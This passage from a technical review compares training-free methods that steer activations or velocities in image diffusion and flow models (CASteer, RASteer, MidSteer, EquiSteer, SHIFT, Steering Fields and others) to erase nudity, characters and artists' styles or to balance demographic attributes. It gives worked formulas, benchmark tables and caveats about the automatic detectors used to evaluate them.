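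In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) later ran CASteer, seven other methods and their own extension of CASteer in one pipeline. CASteer reduced the detections from 612 to 24, which confirms the effect, though it was slightly smaller. SAeUron, with its default settings, left 372 detections, while Gaintseva and colleagues report 18. Such a large difference probably comes from settings rather than chance, so SAeUron's place in rankings of these methods is uncertain.

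Wu and colleagues also compared each COCO picture with the one the unedited model made from the same caption and noise. The average LPIPS, the measure of visible difference used for h-space editing, was 0.351 for CASteer and 0.022 for SPM, which left nudity almost untouched. CASteer thus keeps the general quality of the pictures but often changes their content. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, quality also suffers if the edit is too strong. With clipping, the FID on COCO rose from 13.02 at β = 2 to 36.54 at β = 4, while SDXL and SANA showed no such loss.

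Results for the wider range of harmful content were weaker. Gaintseva and colleagues applied the averaged vector to the same prompts. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged 48.9% of the unedited model's pictures and 25.6% after steering with clipping, compared with 27.0% for Receler, the best competing method. Sexual content fell most, from 60.2% to 20.7%. Hate fell only from 44.2% to 29.0%, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses guidance to push generation away from unsafe content, had a lower rate of 22.5%.

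### A cartoon dog and two artists

For the Snoopy test, Gaintseva and colleagues generated 800 pictures of Snoopy and 800 of each of five other subjects, including Mickey Mouse, a dog and a legislator. The FID here compares each set with the unedited model's pictures. The competing methods must all be trained for each concept. SPM and Receler add small trained modules, and DoCo changes the model itself.

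| Method | CLIP score for Snoopy (lower is better) | CLIP score for Mickey (higher is better) | FID for Mickey (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.5 | 74.7 | – |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 |
| Receler (weaker regularisation) | 45.7 | 55.6 | 143.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 |
| CASteer without clipping | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| CASteer with clipping | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 |

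On these prompts, DoCo suppressed Snoopy about as well as CASteer and disturbed Mickey much less. The argument for CASteer is that DoCo handles some other concepts and prompts badly. In the nudity test, DoCo's images had 906 detections, more than the unedited model's. With Mickey as the suppressed concept, DoCo and SPM often still drew him when the prompt asked for "a mouse from Disneyland". CASteer detects the concept in the layer's output, so the prompt does not need to name it. Gaintseva and colleagues asked people which of two pictures made from such indirect prompts showed less of Mickey. Participants chose CASteer over SPM in 84.3% of answers and SPM in 2.2%, and in the rest they judged that both had removed him.

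People judged that 3.3% of the pictures made with CASteer still contained Snoopy. Wu and colleagues did their own run using CLIP as a classifier, which recognised Snoopy in 98.3% of the unedited pictures and 35.0% of those made with CASteer. The two evaluations used different pictures and different questions, so the figures do not contradict each other, but a classifier can evidently respond to traces that people no longer count as Snoopy.

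Gaintseva and colleagues also tested the two main design choices on Snoopy. The first was measuring the dot product at every patch. When they subtracted a fixed amount of the vector instead, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell only from 78.5 to 76.3, or to 72.7 with twice the amount. The nudity edit at the larger amount raised the FID on COCO to 55.34. A fixed amount large enough to damage other pictures was therefore still too weak to remove the character.

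The second choice was where to edit. Steering the keys and values inside the cross-attention layers suppressed Snoopy less than steering the layers' outputs, and steering the self-attention layers produced pictures unlike anything the model normally makes. Editing a single cross-attention layer had almost no effect. In SDXL, editing only the last 36 cross-attention layers was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, and it changed other artists' styles less than editing every cross-attention layer did. Removing Snoopy required editing all of the layers. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that editing the late layers is enough to change texture, and therefore style, but not to remove a character.

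In the main style test, GPT-4o judged whether pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were in the named artist's style. It answered yes for 95% of the unedited Van Gogh pictures and 25% after steering with clipping. The share for four other famous artists also fell, from 95% to 86%. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, it fell from 80% to 5%, with almost no change for the other contemporary artists. With SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embeddings, the share was 35% for Van Gogh and 40% for McKernan. The other artists' pictures remained recognisable but changed. Their average LPIPS against the unedited pictures was 0.30 in the Van Gogh test, compared with 0.44 for the Van Gogh pictures.

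### What automatic detectors can miss

Most of the evidence on unsafe content depends on NudeNet and Q16, and both make mistakes on generated images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) points out that developers train such classifiers mostly on real photographs, so their accuracy on generated images is uncertain. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of a nudity detector on images with clearly visible nudity, where its overall accuracy was only 68% to 73%. The detector missed exposed body parts and reported ones that were not there.

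False alarms can be frequent. *TEA* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures that FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, made from one set of test prompts. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, rated 11.5% of them as unsafe. Some of the pictures that NudeNet still flagged after suppression showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. Counts from different papers are also not comparable, because the papers use different confidence thresholds. Gaintseva and colleagues counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.6. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. Detector errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 646 to 7, but they could easily change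 the order of methods that score 7, 18 and 23.

A detector also does not measure whether the image still matches the prompt. If a prompt describes a person on a beach and the steered model draws an empty beach, NudeNet finds nothing and the method gets a perfect score on that prompt. Tests on COCO captions do not reveal this failure, because the captions describe ordinary scenes where the edit has little to remove. Some evaluations, such as the one in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), now use a vision-language model as the main judge because it can consider the image's context. Such judges have their own standards of severity, so a disagreement with NudeNet does not by itself show which is wrong. Suppressed concepts can also sometimes be recovered, so a low detection count does not prove that the model can no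 longer depict them.

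## Replacing one concept with another and protecting the rest

When CASteer removed Snoopy it also altered Mickey Mouse, and when it removed Van Gogh's style it altered other painters' styles. Related concepts suffer because their directions overlap. Suppose the direction of the concept to erase is f = (1, 0) and that of a concept to keep is r = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Projection removal of f from r gives

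r − 0.6f = (0, 0.8)

The kept concept loses 36% of its squared length, and its dot product with r falls from 1 to 0.64. CASteer's default reflection subtracts twice as much and leaves (−0.6, 0.8), whose dot product with r is 0.28. Clipping doesn't help, because the kept concept's dot product with the removed direction is positive.

Wu and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, CASteer at its default threshold edited 65% of the activations from concepts it should have left alone and missed 21% of those from the target concept. A higher threshold spares more activations from other concepts but misses more from the target. In one of their examples, erasing the video-game character Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

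### Taking the shared part out of the direction

RASteer, an extension of CASteer, changes the steering direction f itself. The experimenter lists the concepts to keep and computes a steering vector for each, in the same way as for the target. At every layer and denoising step, a singular value decomposition turns these vectors into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k that span the same subspace. The first remedy, retain-orthogonal steering, removes the part of f that lies in this subspace and rescales the rest to length 1.

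If r is the only concept to keep, the part f shares with r is 0.6r = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it from f leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so the new direction is d = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of d and r is 0, so an edit along d leaves r unchanged.

Removing the shared part weakens erasure. An activation equal to f has a dot product of 0.8 with d. Reflecting it along d gives (−0.28, 0.96), whereas reflecting it along f gives (−1, 0). In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Snoopy was the target and stayed recognisable after they removed the whole shared part.

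The second remedy, overlap-adaptive calibration, therefore removes only a fraction λ of the shared part and sets that fraction from the measured overlap o:

o = Σᵢ (uᵢ·f)², λ = 1 − o

In the example, o = 0.36 and λ = 0.64. The direction becomes f − 0.64 × 0.6r, rescaled to length 1, which is about (0.93, −0.37). Its dot products with f and r are 0.93 and 0.26, which fall between those for the original direction (1 and 0.6) and those for full removal (0.8 and 0). The steering strength β is fixed for each model, so the overlap affects only how far the direction turns.

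This rule protects closely related concepts least. At an overlap of 0.9, λ is 0.1, and the dot product with the kept concept falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a large overlap leaves little to steer along.

The experiments erased one or more of four cartoon characters, or one of four artists' styles, and treated the rest of the group as concepts to keep. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised a concept, and the FID between a kept concept's pictures before and after the edit. RECE rewrites the cross-attention weights.

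| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Snoopy recognised after erasing him | Mickey recognised | FID for Mickey | Van Gogh recognised after erasing him | FID for Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0 | 99.6% | 0 |
| SPM | 77.5% | 98.8% | 36 | 90.4% | 22 |
| RECE | 46.2% | 99.6% | 92 | 47.1% | 84 |
| CASteer | 35.0% | 94.6% | 180 | 33.3% | 200 |
| RASteer | 10.8% | 99.6% | 82 | 32.9% | 79 |

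RASteer removed Snoopy more thoroughly than CASteer and disturbed Mickey less than half as much. For Van Gogh, the gain was almost entirely in protecting other artists. Recognition barely changed, and the CLIP score for Van Gogh was higher with RASteer (23.4) than with CASteer (20.4), which suggests that more of the style survived. On the prompts for unsafe content, there were 13 detections of exposed body parts with RASteer, compared with 24 with CASteer.

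The advantage is smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Recognition of Van Gogh was 18.3% with RASteer and 34.2% with CASteer, but RASteer disturbed all three other artists slightly more. For Rembrandt, its FID was 157, against 138 for CASteer. On SDXL, when Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob were erased together, recognition of Snoopy was 19.2% with RASteer and 46.7% with CASteer, and the FID for Pikachu was 55 with RASteer and 83 with CASteer.

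These tests measure the concepts on RASteer's protected list, so they give little evidence about characters missing from it. On ordinary COCO captions, a broader check, the average LPIPS distance from the unedited model's images was 0.304 with RASteer and 0.351 with CASteer, a modest improvement for RASteer. Wu and colleagues warn that RASteer may still damage concepts the list represents poorly.

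### Turning horses into motorcycles

Sometimes an operator wants to replace one concept with a specific other concept. Gaintseva and colleagues call this concept switching in their work on MidSteer, and their main example uses horses and motorcycles. Suppose horse activations average (1, 0) and motorcycle activations average (0, 1). The direction from motorcycle to horse, scaled to length 1, is s = (0.71, −0.71). Reflection along s sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which turns horses into motorcycles as intended. It also sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), so a user who asks for a motorcycle gets a horse.

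An existing method called LEACE finds the affine edit, h' = Ah + b, that removes the linear relation between activations and a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Gaintseva and colleagues first adapt it to switching by requiring the covariance with the concept label Z to change sign:

Cov(AX + b, Z) = −Cov(X, Z)

Here X is the activation, treated as a random vector, and Z is 1 for a horse and 0 for a motorcycle. The resulting edit, LEACE-Switch, accounts for how activations vary in general, but it is still a two-way swap. It also assumes that every activation belongs to one of the two concepts, so it does not allow for a third, such as a cow.

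MidSteer drops that assumption and gives each concept its own label, Z₁ for horses and Z₂ for motorcycles. It looks for the A and b that

minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

After the edit, then, horses must have the linear relation to the activations that motorcycles had before. Write p for Cov(X, Z₁), q for Cov(X, Z₂), μ for the mean activation and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the solution simplifies to

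h' = h + m(q − p), with m = pᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (pᵀΣ⁻¹p)

The number m measures how much "horse" the activation contains, and the edit replaces that amount of p with the same amount of q. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which all activations vary widely. With μ = 0, Σ = I, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), a horse's activation at (1, 0) has m = 1 and moves to (0, 1), while a motorcycle's activation at (0, 1) has m = 0 and stays there.

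The theorem applies only if p is nonzero, so the layer's activations must contain some linear information about horses. With several pairs at once, the source vectors must be linearly independent. If Σ is not invertible, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse, and p and q must lie in the space in which the activations vary. Setting q to zero turns the formula into ordinary LEACE erasure. The guarantee covers only the average size of the change and the linear relation to the labels, so the pictures may still look wrong.

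Gaintseva and colleagues estimate Σ once per model from 50,000 samples, and p and q from 1,000 prompts per concept. As with CASteer's removal, they can build the edit into the weights. They tested the switch on SDXL with 80 prompt templates and 10 random seeds per template. The scores below are CLIP scores, where a value near 50 means the concept is absent. The FID compares the pictures with those of the unedited model.

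| Prompt and measure | Unedited | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse: score for horse | 71.0 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Horse: score for motorcycle | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Motorcycle: score for motorcycle | 70.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| Motorcycle: FID | – | 212.4 | 207.6 | 12.7 |
| Cow: score for cow | 72.7 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Cow: FID | – | 42.7 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
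| Dog: score for dog | 66.3 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Dog: FID | – | 28.6 | 20.8 | 20.7 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged when the prompt asked for them. LEACE-Switch protects cows and dogs almost as well as MidSteer, so the improvement over reflection on those animals comes from taking Σ into account. The comparison uses reflection without clipping. Clipping should also leave motorcycles unchanged, because their dot product with s is negative.

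Gaintseva and colleagues also switched violence to peace on both SDXL and SANA. The fairest comparison is between settings that suppress violence about equally. On SANA, MidSteer at β = 2 and reflection at β = 4 lowered the violence score from 61.8 to 53.1 and 52.8, respectively. Pictures from prompts about peace then had an FID of 58.6 with MidSteer and 165.0 with reflection. Reflection did better on prompts about anger, with an FID of 69.2 against MidSteer's 95.7. On SDXL, a similar comparison (MidSteer at β = 2, reflection at β = 3) favoured MidSteer for anger too, at 83.2 against 100.9.

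The formula explains how MidSteer can harm a neighbouring concept. Any activation with a positive m receives some of the target, and β multiplies the amount. An activation with m = 0.3 gets 0.3 of q at β = 1 and 0.9 at β = 3. RASteer protects a list of other concepts, but MidSteer's constraint does not. In the language model Llama-2-7B, switching chihuahuas to muffins at β = 5 lowered the dog score of texts about dogs from 9.7 to 3.7 out of 10 and raised their muffin score from 0 to 3.1. At β = 3, the chihuahuas were already almost gone and the dog score was still 9.5.

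### Balancing attributes across pictures

Replacing one concept with another steers every picture toward the same concept. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) instead uses steering vectors to spread pictures evenly over the values of an attribute. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a woman in 3.0% of its pictures of a CEO and a man in 0.7% of its pictures of a nurse. For each new picture, EquiSteer picks a value such as "male" or "female" at random, with equal probability, and steers toward it. It builds its vectors from contrasting prompts, as CASteer does.

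A prompt such as "a photo of a male nurse" already specifies a gender, so the method first checks for such prompts. At the first denoising step and one chosen layer, it computes the dot product of each image patch's activation with the vector for each value, such as male or female. It takes the largest result for each value, because the evidence may appear in only part of the image. The threshold for each value is halfway between the average of this maximum on prompts that name the value and its average on neutral prompts. If the maximum for any value exceeds its threshold, the model generates the image without steering.

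Otherwise the method removes every direction for that attribute from the cross-attention output c and then adds the chosen one:

c' = (I − UUᵀ)c + αsₐ

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions for all the values, and sₐ is the vector for the chosen value a. Removing the old signal first prevents pictures with mixed attributes. The strength α is the average maximum dot product on prompts that name the value, computed separately for each layer and step.

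Gaintseva and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight professions with neutral prompts and classified them with CLIP. Their parity gap is the distance between a value's observed share and an equal share, so for gender, 0 means an even split and 0.5 means one gender never appears. Their method reduced the gap for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.403 to 0.051. TEI, another training-free method, which changes the prompt's embeddings, reduced it to 0.167. The share of men among nurses rose to 43.2% with their method, compared with 3.9% with TEI.

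Adding the vector at the calibrated strength gave a neutral gap of 0.165, and removing the old signal first reduced it to 0.095. But removal worsened the results for prompts that named a gender. On a scale where 0.5 means that the pictures always show the gender named, the score for prompts naming men fell from 0.379 to 0.230. The threshold test raised this score to 0.495 and brought the neutral gap down to its final value.

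| Attribute (number of values) | SDXL, before → after | SANA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 0.381 → 0.075 | 0.473 → 0.097 |
| Race (5) | 0.172 → 0.042 | 0.178 → 0.039 |
| Age (3) | 0.276 → 0.115 | 0.387 → 0.060 |
| Body type (3) | 0.317 → 0.220 | 0.390 → 0.231 |
| Eyeglasses (2) | 0.270 → 0.085 | 0.234 → 0.175 |

Body type improved least on SDXL. The method could not use prompts to build a "without eyeglasses" vector, because diffusion models often draw glasses that a prompt tells them to omit. It removes the eyeglasses direction instead. CLIP was unreliable for eyeglasses, so Gaintseva and colleagues scored that attribute with BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They also had two people label 600 pictures to validate GPT-4o as a judge. For every attribute, GPT-4o found reductions at least as large as the standard classifiers did.

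They balanced gender, race, age and body type together by running the procedure for one attribute after another. All four gaps shrank, but their sizes differed from those in the separate runs. On SANA, the race gap was 0.111 after the combined run and 0.039 when race was balanced alone, while the gender gap was 0.009 after the combined run and 0.097 alone. If the attributes' directions overlap, each edit also changes what the other edits set, which could explain these differences.

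Picture quality on COCO captions hardly changed, with the CLIP score on SANA falling from 26.93 to 26.77. The method also worked on rephrased and longer prompts without new calibration. It was weakest for scenes with several people on SANA, where the gap for gender fell only from 0.295 to 0.155. The threshold test gives one result for the whole picture, so it cannot leave one person unchanged while balancing another.

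## Steering diffusion transformers and flow models

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, two families of diffusion transformers, lack both the cross-attention layers that CASteer edits and an h-space, so researchers had to intervene elsewhere in the model.

In double-stream blocks, text and image tokens have separate weights, and joint attention gives each image token a mix of information from the prompt and from the rest of the image. Flux.1 has 19 of these blocks and 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both kinds of token. The prompt also affects the model through the pooled embedding, a single vector that CLIP computes from it. The model combines this vector with the time step to rescale the activations in every block.

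These generators are also flow models. In training, a picture x₀ and noise ε form a mixture

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

and the network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until t = 0. For a pixel with x₀ = 2 and ε = 10, the velocity is 8, and a step of 0.25 moves the pixel from 10 to 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8.

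### Disturbing one block at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, looked for the right place to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by adding random noise to the output of one of its 24 blocks at a time. Noise in an early block made the picture unrecognisable, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. Noise in a middle block damaged the main subject, such as Taylor Swift's face or the swirling sky of a Van Gogh. In the attention maps, the tokens for "Taylor Swift" lined up with her face only in the middle blocks.

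The evidence for these roles is a set of example images. Noise in an early block also passes through more later blocks, so it would probably do more damage whatever the block's role. A block that is easy to damage is not necessarily a good place to steer. The steering experiments are more informative because they separate the block that supplies the vector from the blocks that receive it.

Li and colleagues build a vector from prompt pairs such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". They take the activations of the text tokens that differ between the two prompts, at block 10 and halfway through denoising, and average the differences over the pairs. They then add this vector to every text token at every denoising step. The table gives results for five celebrities. A detector scored how recognisable each person was, and a second model scored the pictures' visual appeal.

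| Blocks that receive the vector | Celebrity score (lower is better) | Visual appeal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 5.62 |
| Several late blocks | 0.647 | 5.50 |
| Several middle blocks | 0.547 | 5.54 |
| Several early blocks | 0.322 | 5.27 |
| Blocks 3 to 10 | 0.020 | 5.52 |
| Blocks 1 to 10, each with its own vector | 0.029 | 5.34 |

Steering only the middle blocks hardly worked, although they had stood out in the noise test. The best results came from taking the vector from a middle block and adding it from an early block onward. Vectors taken from early blocks removed the celebrities even more thoroughly (0.002), but visual appeal fell to 5.05. Any block from 9 to 13 worked, not just block 10.

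On Flux.1, the method lowered the celebrity score from 0.613 to 0.014. The best competing method, ESD, which retrains the model, scored 0.059. On four sets of prompts written to provoke nudity despite safeguards, the method lowered nudity scores from a range of 0.075–0.435 to 0.013–0.057. These prompts came from existing collections, so they do not test an attacker who adapts to the steering.

### The text stream after each block

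*SHIFT* starts from the fact that a transformer block adds its update R to its input X, so an experimenter can steer either the update or the sum X + R. Suppose the text activation entering a block is (1, 0) for a prompt without the concept and (1, 2) for the same prompt with it, and the block's updates are (1, 1) and (2, 1). The outputs are then (2, 1) and (3, 3). Adding the difference between the updates, (1, 0), to the first output gives (3, 1), which still lacks the difference between the inputs, (0, 2). Adding the difference between the outputs, (1, 2), gives (3, 3).

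The match is exact only for a single pair and an unscaled difference. Konovalova and colleagues average over many pairs and rescale the result, and steering the earlier blocks closes part of the gap anyway. They therefore also compared the two places experimentally on Flux.1 schnell, a distilled version that needs only four denoising steps. Steering the attention output suppressed Snoopy about as much as steering the text stream after each block (the CLIP score fell from 28.0 to 18.6 and 18.7, respectively), but it changed other characters more, with an FID for Pikachu of 74 compared with 40 for the text stream. For nudity, steering the text stream also seems to damage ordinary pictures less, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper gives FIDs on COCO captions of 33.9 in one comparison and 68.7 in another for what appears to be the same attention setting.

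To build the vectors, Konovalova and colleagues write 20 prompt pairs for an object or style and 135 for nudity, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". They record the text activations after each of the 19 double-stream blocks, at the first denoising step only. They average the differences between the paired prompts' activations for each of the 512 text-token positions and scale each average to length 1. A concept therefore has 19 × 512 directions of 3,072 numbers each, whereas Li and colleagues use a single vector. In a test on the attention output, separate directions for each token position lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.3 to 15.9, while one direction averaged over the tokens lowered it only to 22.8. The separate directions also changed the other characters more.

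The steering strength depends on the prompt:

α = γ · c · η

Here γ is a fixed base strength. The gate c is the cosine between the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the concept's name, clipped to between 0 and 0.15. A linear classifier at each block estimates the probability p that the concept is still present in the text activations, and the factor η is approximately p/(1 − p), with a maximum of 20. For example, with γ = 225, a cosine of 0.15 or more and p = 0.5, α = 225 × 0.15 × 1 = 33.75. An unrelated prompt with a cosine of 0 gets no steering. To remove a concept, the method subtracts αv from each text token's activation and restores the activation's original length. To add a concept, it adds αv instead.

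It also shifts the pooled embedding by the difference between the CLIP vectors with and without the concept. This shift alone lowered Snoopy's score only from 28.0 to 26.5, so most of the effect comes from the blocks.

### How long the steering lasts

On Flux.1 schnell, reusing the first-step directions at every step lowered Snoopy's score to 18.7, the same as using separate directions for each step. Steering only the first two of the four steps gave 18.8, and steering only the last two gave 26.5.

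Li and colleagues also use one vector at every step. They attribute its success to the straight path that flow models follow from noise to image, but the measurements on Flux.1 schnell suggest a different reason. The concept's direction becomes less and less like its first-step direction, but the text stream has little influence by the later steps. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of the same model in which text-stream features account for 89.9% of the measured influence on the output at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The vector seems to work because it fits the steps at which the text stream most affects the output.

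Early blocks also had the largest effect. Steering only blocks 0 to 6 lowered Snoopy's score to 21.7, while steering only blocks 12 to 18 lowered it to 26.2. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result that the vector has to be added early.

### Removing, adding and switching concepts

The table gives the main removal results. The nudity column counts the body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts, and the other columns give CLIP scores from the Snoopy test. The directions for Flux.1 dev, the full 28-step model, came from the distilled version.

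| Model | Nudity detections | Score for Snoopy (removed) | Score for Mickey (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 schnell | 612 → 105 | 28.0 → 14.4 | 26.7 → 25.5 |
| Flux.1 dev | 605 → 156 | 27.4 → 13.8 | 26.2 → 26.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 267 → 29 | 29.2 → 18.8 | 26.8 → 26.7 |

On Flux.1 schnell, the best competing method, which retrains the model for each concept, left 342 nudity detections. Image quality on COCO captions hardly changed, as FID went from 31.63 to 31.91. Directions computed on Flux.1 dev itself left 152 detections, about as many as those computed on schnell. The nudity directions of the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, so distillation largely preserved them.

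The gate seems to do more than filter keywords, even though it compares the prompt with the concept's name. Only 72 of the 4,703 I2P prompts refer to nudity explicitly, and detections fell by about 73% on the others. With Snoopy as the target, the score for the prompt "Charlie Brown's dog" fell from 24.6 to 17.0. Konovalova and colleagues did not test prompts optimised to evade the gate.

Steering Flux.1 schnell away from Van Gogh's style lowered the share of pictures in which GPT-4o recognised him from 80% to 20%, while recognition of four other painters fell from 84.6% to 81.3%. Suppressing seven kinds of harmful content at once lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 40.6% to 14.0%. This is a weaker test of combining concepts than it seems, because the directions for the harmful categories were nearly parallel (average cosine 0.89), so adding them amounts to steering more strongly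 in one direction.

Small objects were much harder to remove. Even at the highest strength tested, glasses remained in 52% of the pictures, down from 93%, and hats in 48%, down from 90%. Stronger steering also changed the picture more outside the object, raising the LPIPS distance there from 0.27 to 0.54. The method redirects the whole generation and cannot confine the edit to one region.

The evidence for the other two uses is limited. Konovalova and colleagues show example pictures of adding a smile and of switching a woman to a man or an old person to a young one, but give no success rates. Li and colleagues' method always replaces one concept with another, because its vector points from the unwanted concept to a chosen substitute. They show Monet's style changing to pixel art, photorealism and monochrome, and measure how much of the original style is gone, but not how reliably the substitute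 appears.

### Fixed vectors in place of reinforcement learning

Developers often improve a finished generator by reinforcement learning (RL). They score its pictures with a reward, such as a model trained on human preferences, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The adjusted weights change each token's activation differently. Meral and colleagues tested whether a skill like writing requested text in a picture needs that flexibility, which seems necessary because every prompt asks for different words.

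They took eight public RL-tuned models and, for each, froze the original model and added steering vectors to its block outputs. The vectors differ by block and stream as well as by guidance pass and half of the steps, but they are the same for every prompt, every token in a stream and every random seed. The fitting procedure adjusts them to minimise the average of

‖v_steered(xₜ) − v_RL(xₜ)‖²

where v_steered and v_RL are the velocities that the steered original and the RL-tuned model predict for the same noisy picture and prompt. The reward plays no part in the fitting. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contain 0.29 million numbers, against 18.8 million in the RL-trained LoRA (a compact add-on to a model's weights).

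The table gives the share of the RL-tuned model's reward gain that the vectors recovered. For comparison, it includes mean-difference vectors, which are the average difference in activations between the original and the RL-tuned model.

| Model | Reward | Mean-difference vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | The same, without a penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
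| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Correct written text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Flux.1 dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Flux.1 dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The standard language-model recipe therefore missed most of the gain on the two most prompt-specific skills, even though an effective fixed vector existed for each. For written text, the fitted vectors kept 96% of their gain when only the part perpendicular to the mean-difference vectors was used. A failed mean-difference vector therefore doesn't show that steering is impossible at that layer.

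Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly by reinforcement learning, starting from zero. These vectors reached 103.6% of the RL-tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on written text. The fitted vectors raised the PickScore by 1.42 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.70. A LoRA with as many parameters, whose effect can depend on the input, did not do detectably better on any of the seven RL-tuned models they tested. The vectors also reproduced the side effects of RL. The PickScore vectors reduced the variety among pictures made from one prompt to 0.52 of the original, as RL tuning did.

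### How one vector produces different words

In joint attention, an image token's output is m·a + (1 − m)·b, where m is the share of its attention that goes to the text tokens, a is the weighted average of the text values, and b is the weighted average of the image values. Suppose steering adds the same vector δₖ to every text key and the same vector δᵥ to every text value. Meral and colleagues show that the share changes from m to m′, and the output by the amount on the second line:

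m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δₖ/√d)

change in output = (m′ − m)(a − b) + m′δᵥ

The image token's query q determines how much its attention moves. Suppose two image tokens each give half their attention to the text. If q·δₖ/√d is 1.1 for the first, the odds of attending to the text rise from 1 to about 3, so the text's share of its attention becomes 0.75. If q·δₖ is 0 for the second, the share stays at 0.5. The first token now takes in more information from the prompt, and that information depends on the prompt's words. In a cross-attention layer, m is always 1, so the shift in the keys has no effect and every image token receives the same δᵥ. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normalises the activations before attention, so the real shifts differ between tokens and the formula is a simplification.

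Meral and colleagues found support for this route by letting the image tokens read the unsteered model's text keys and values while keeping everything else steered. Only 20.5% of the gain on written text and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore remained. With the same change, the RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of their gains, respectively.

Steering the image stream also works. Vectors fitted for the image stream alone, over all steps and both passes, recovered 91.4% of the gain on written text and 84.9% on PickScore. Vectors fitted for the text stream alone, in the early steps and the prompted pass, recovered 89.5% and 73.7%.

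### Where fixed vectors fall short

Fixed vectors do worse when fine-tuning teaches the model something new, as DreamBooth does by training a generator on a few pictures of one subject. For six invented people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of DreamBooth's gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. The vectors captured a subject's general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. Meral and colleagues suggest that RL mostly steers a model toward what it can already compute, which would explain why the vectors do worse with DreamBooth than with RL.

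Meral and colleagues state in their title that RL post-training "is" activation steering, but their experiments show only that fixed vectors are enough to recover most of the gain in reward. They do not claim that the RL-tuned models depend on such vectors. The vectors also match the RL-tuned models' behaviour less closely than their reward. For written text, the vectors closed only 68.9% of the gap between the two models' velocities. All eight models used one family of RL methods, and four other RL-tuned video models had no clear gain to recover.

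### Changing the velocity instead of the activations

Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, leave the activations alone and edit the velocity that moves the picture. At each step, the flow model runs on the same noisy picture with up to three prompts. They are the user's request, a target such as "clothed" and a concept to avoid such as "nude". The sampler then uses the combined velocity

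v* = (v_request + μ·v_target − λ·v_avoid) / (1 + μ − λ)

where μ and λ set the strength of attraction and repulsion, and 1 + μ − λ must be positive. With μ = 1, λ = 0.5, v_request = (2, 1), v_target = (0, 1) and v_avoid = (2, 0), the result is (1, 2)/1.5 = (0.67, 1.33). For the safety tests, the target and the concept to avoid are averages of the embeddings of 50 prompts each.

Facchiano and colleagues argue that a fixed steering vector cannot suit every stage of generation, and their method instead recomputes the direction from the current picture. The results on activation steering weaken this argument. A fixed shift in the activations changes the velocity differently for each prompt and noisy picture, because later layers still respond to the input. In SHIFT, directions recomputed for every step worked no better than those from the first step, and Meral and colleagues gained almost nothing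 on PickScore from a second set of vectors for the late steps.

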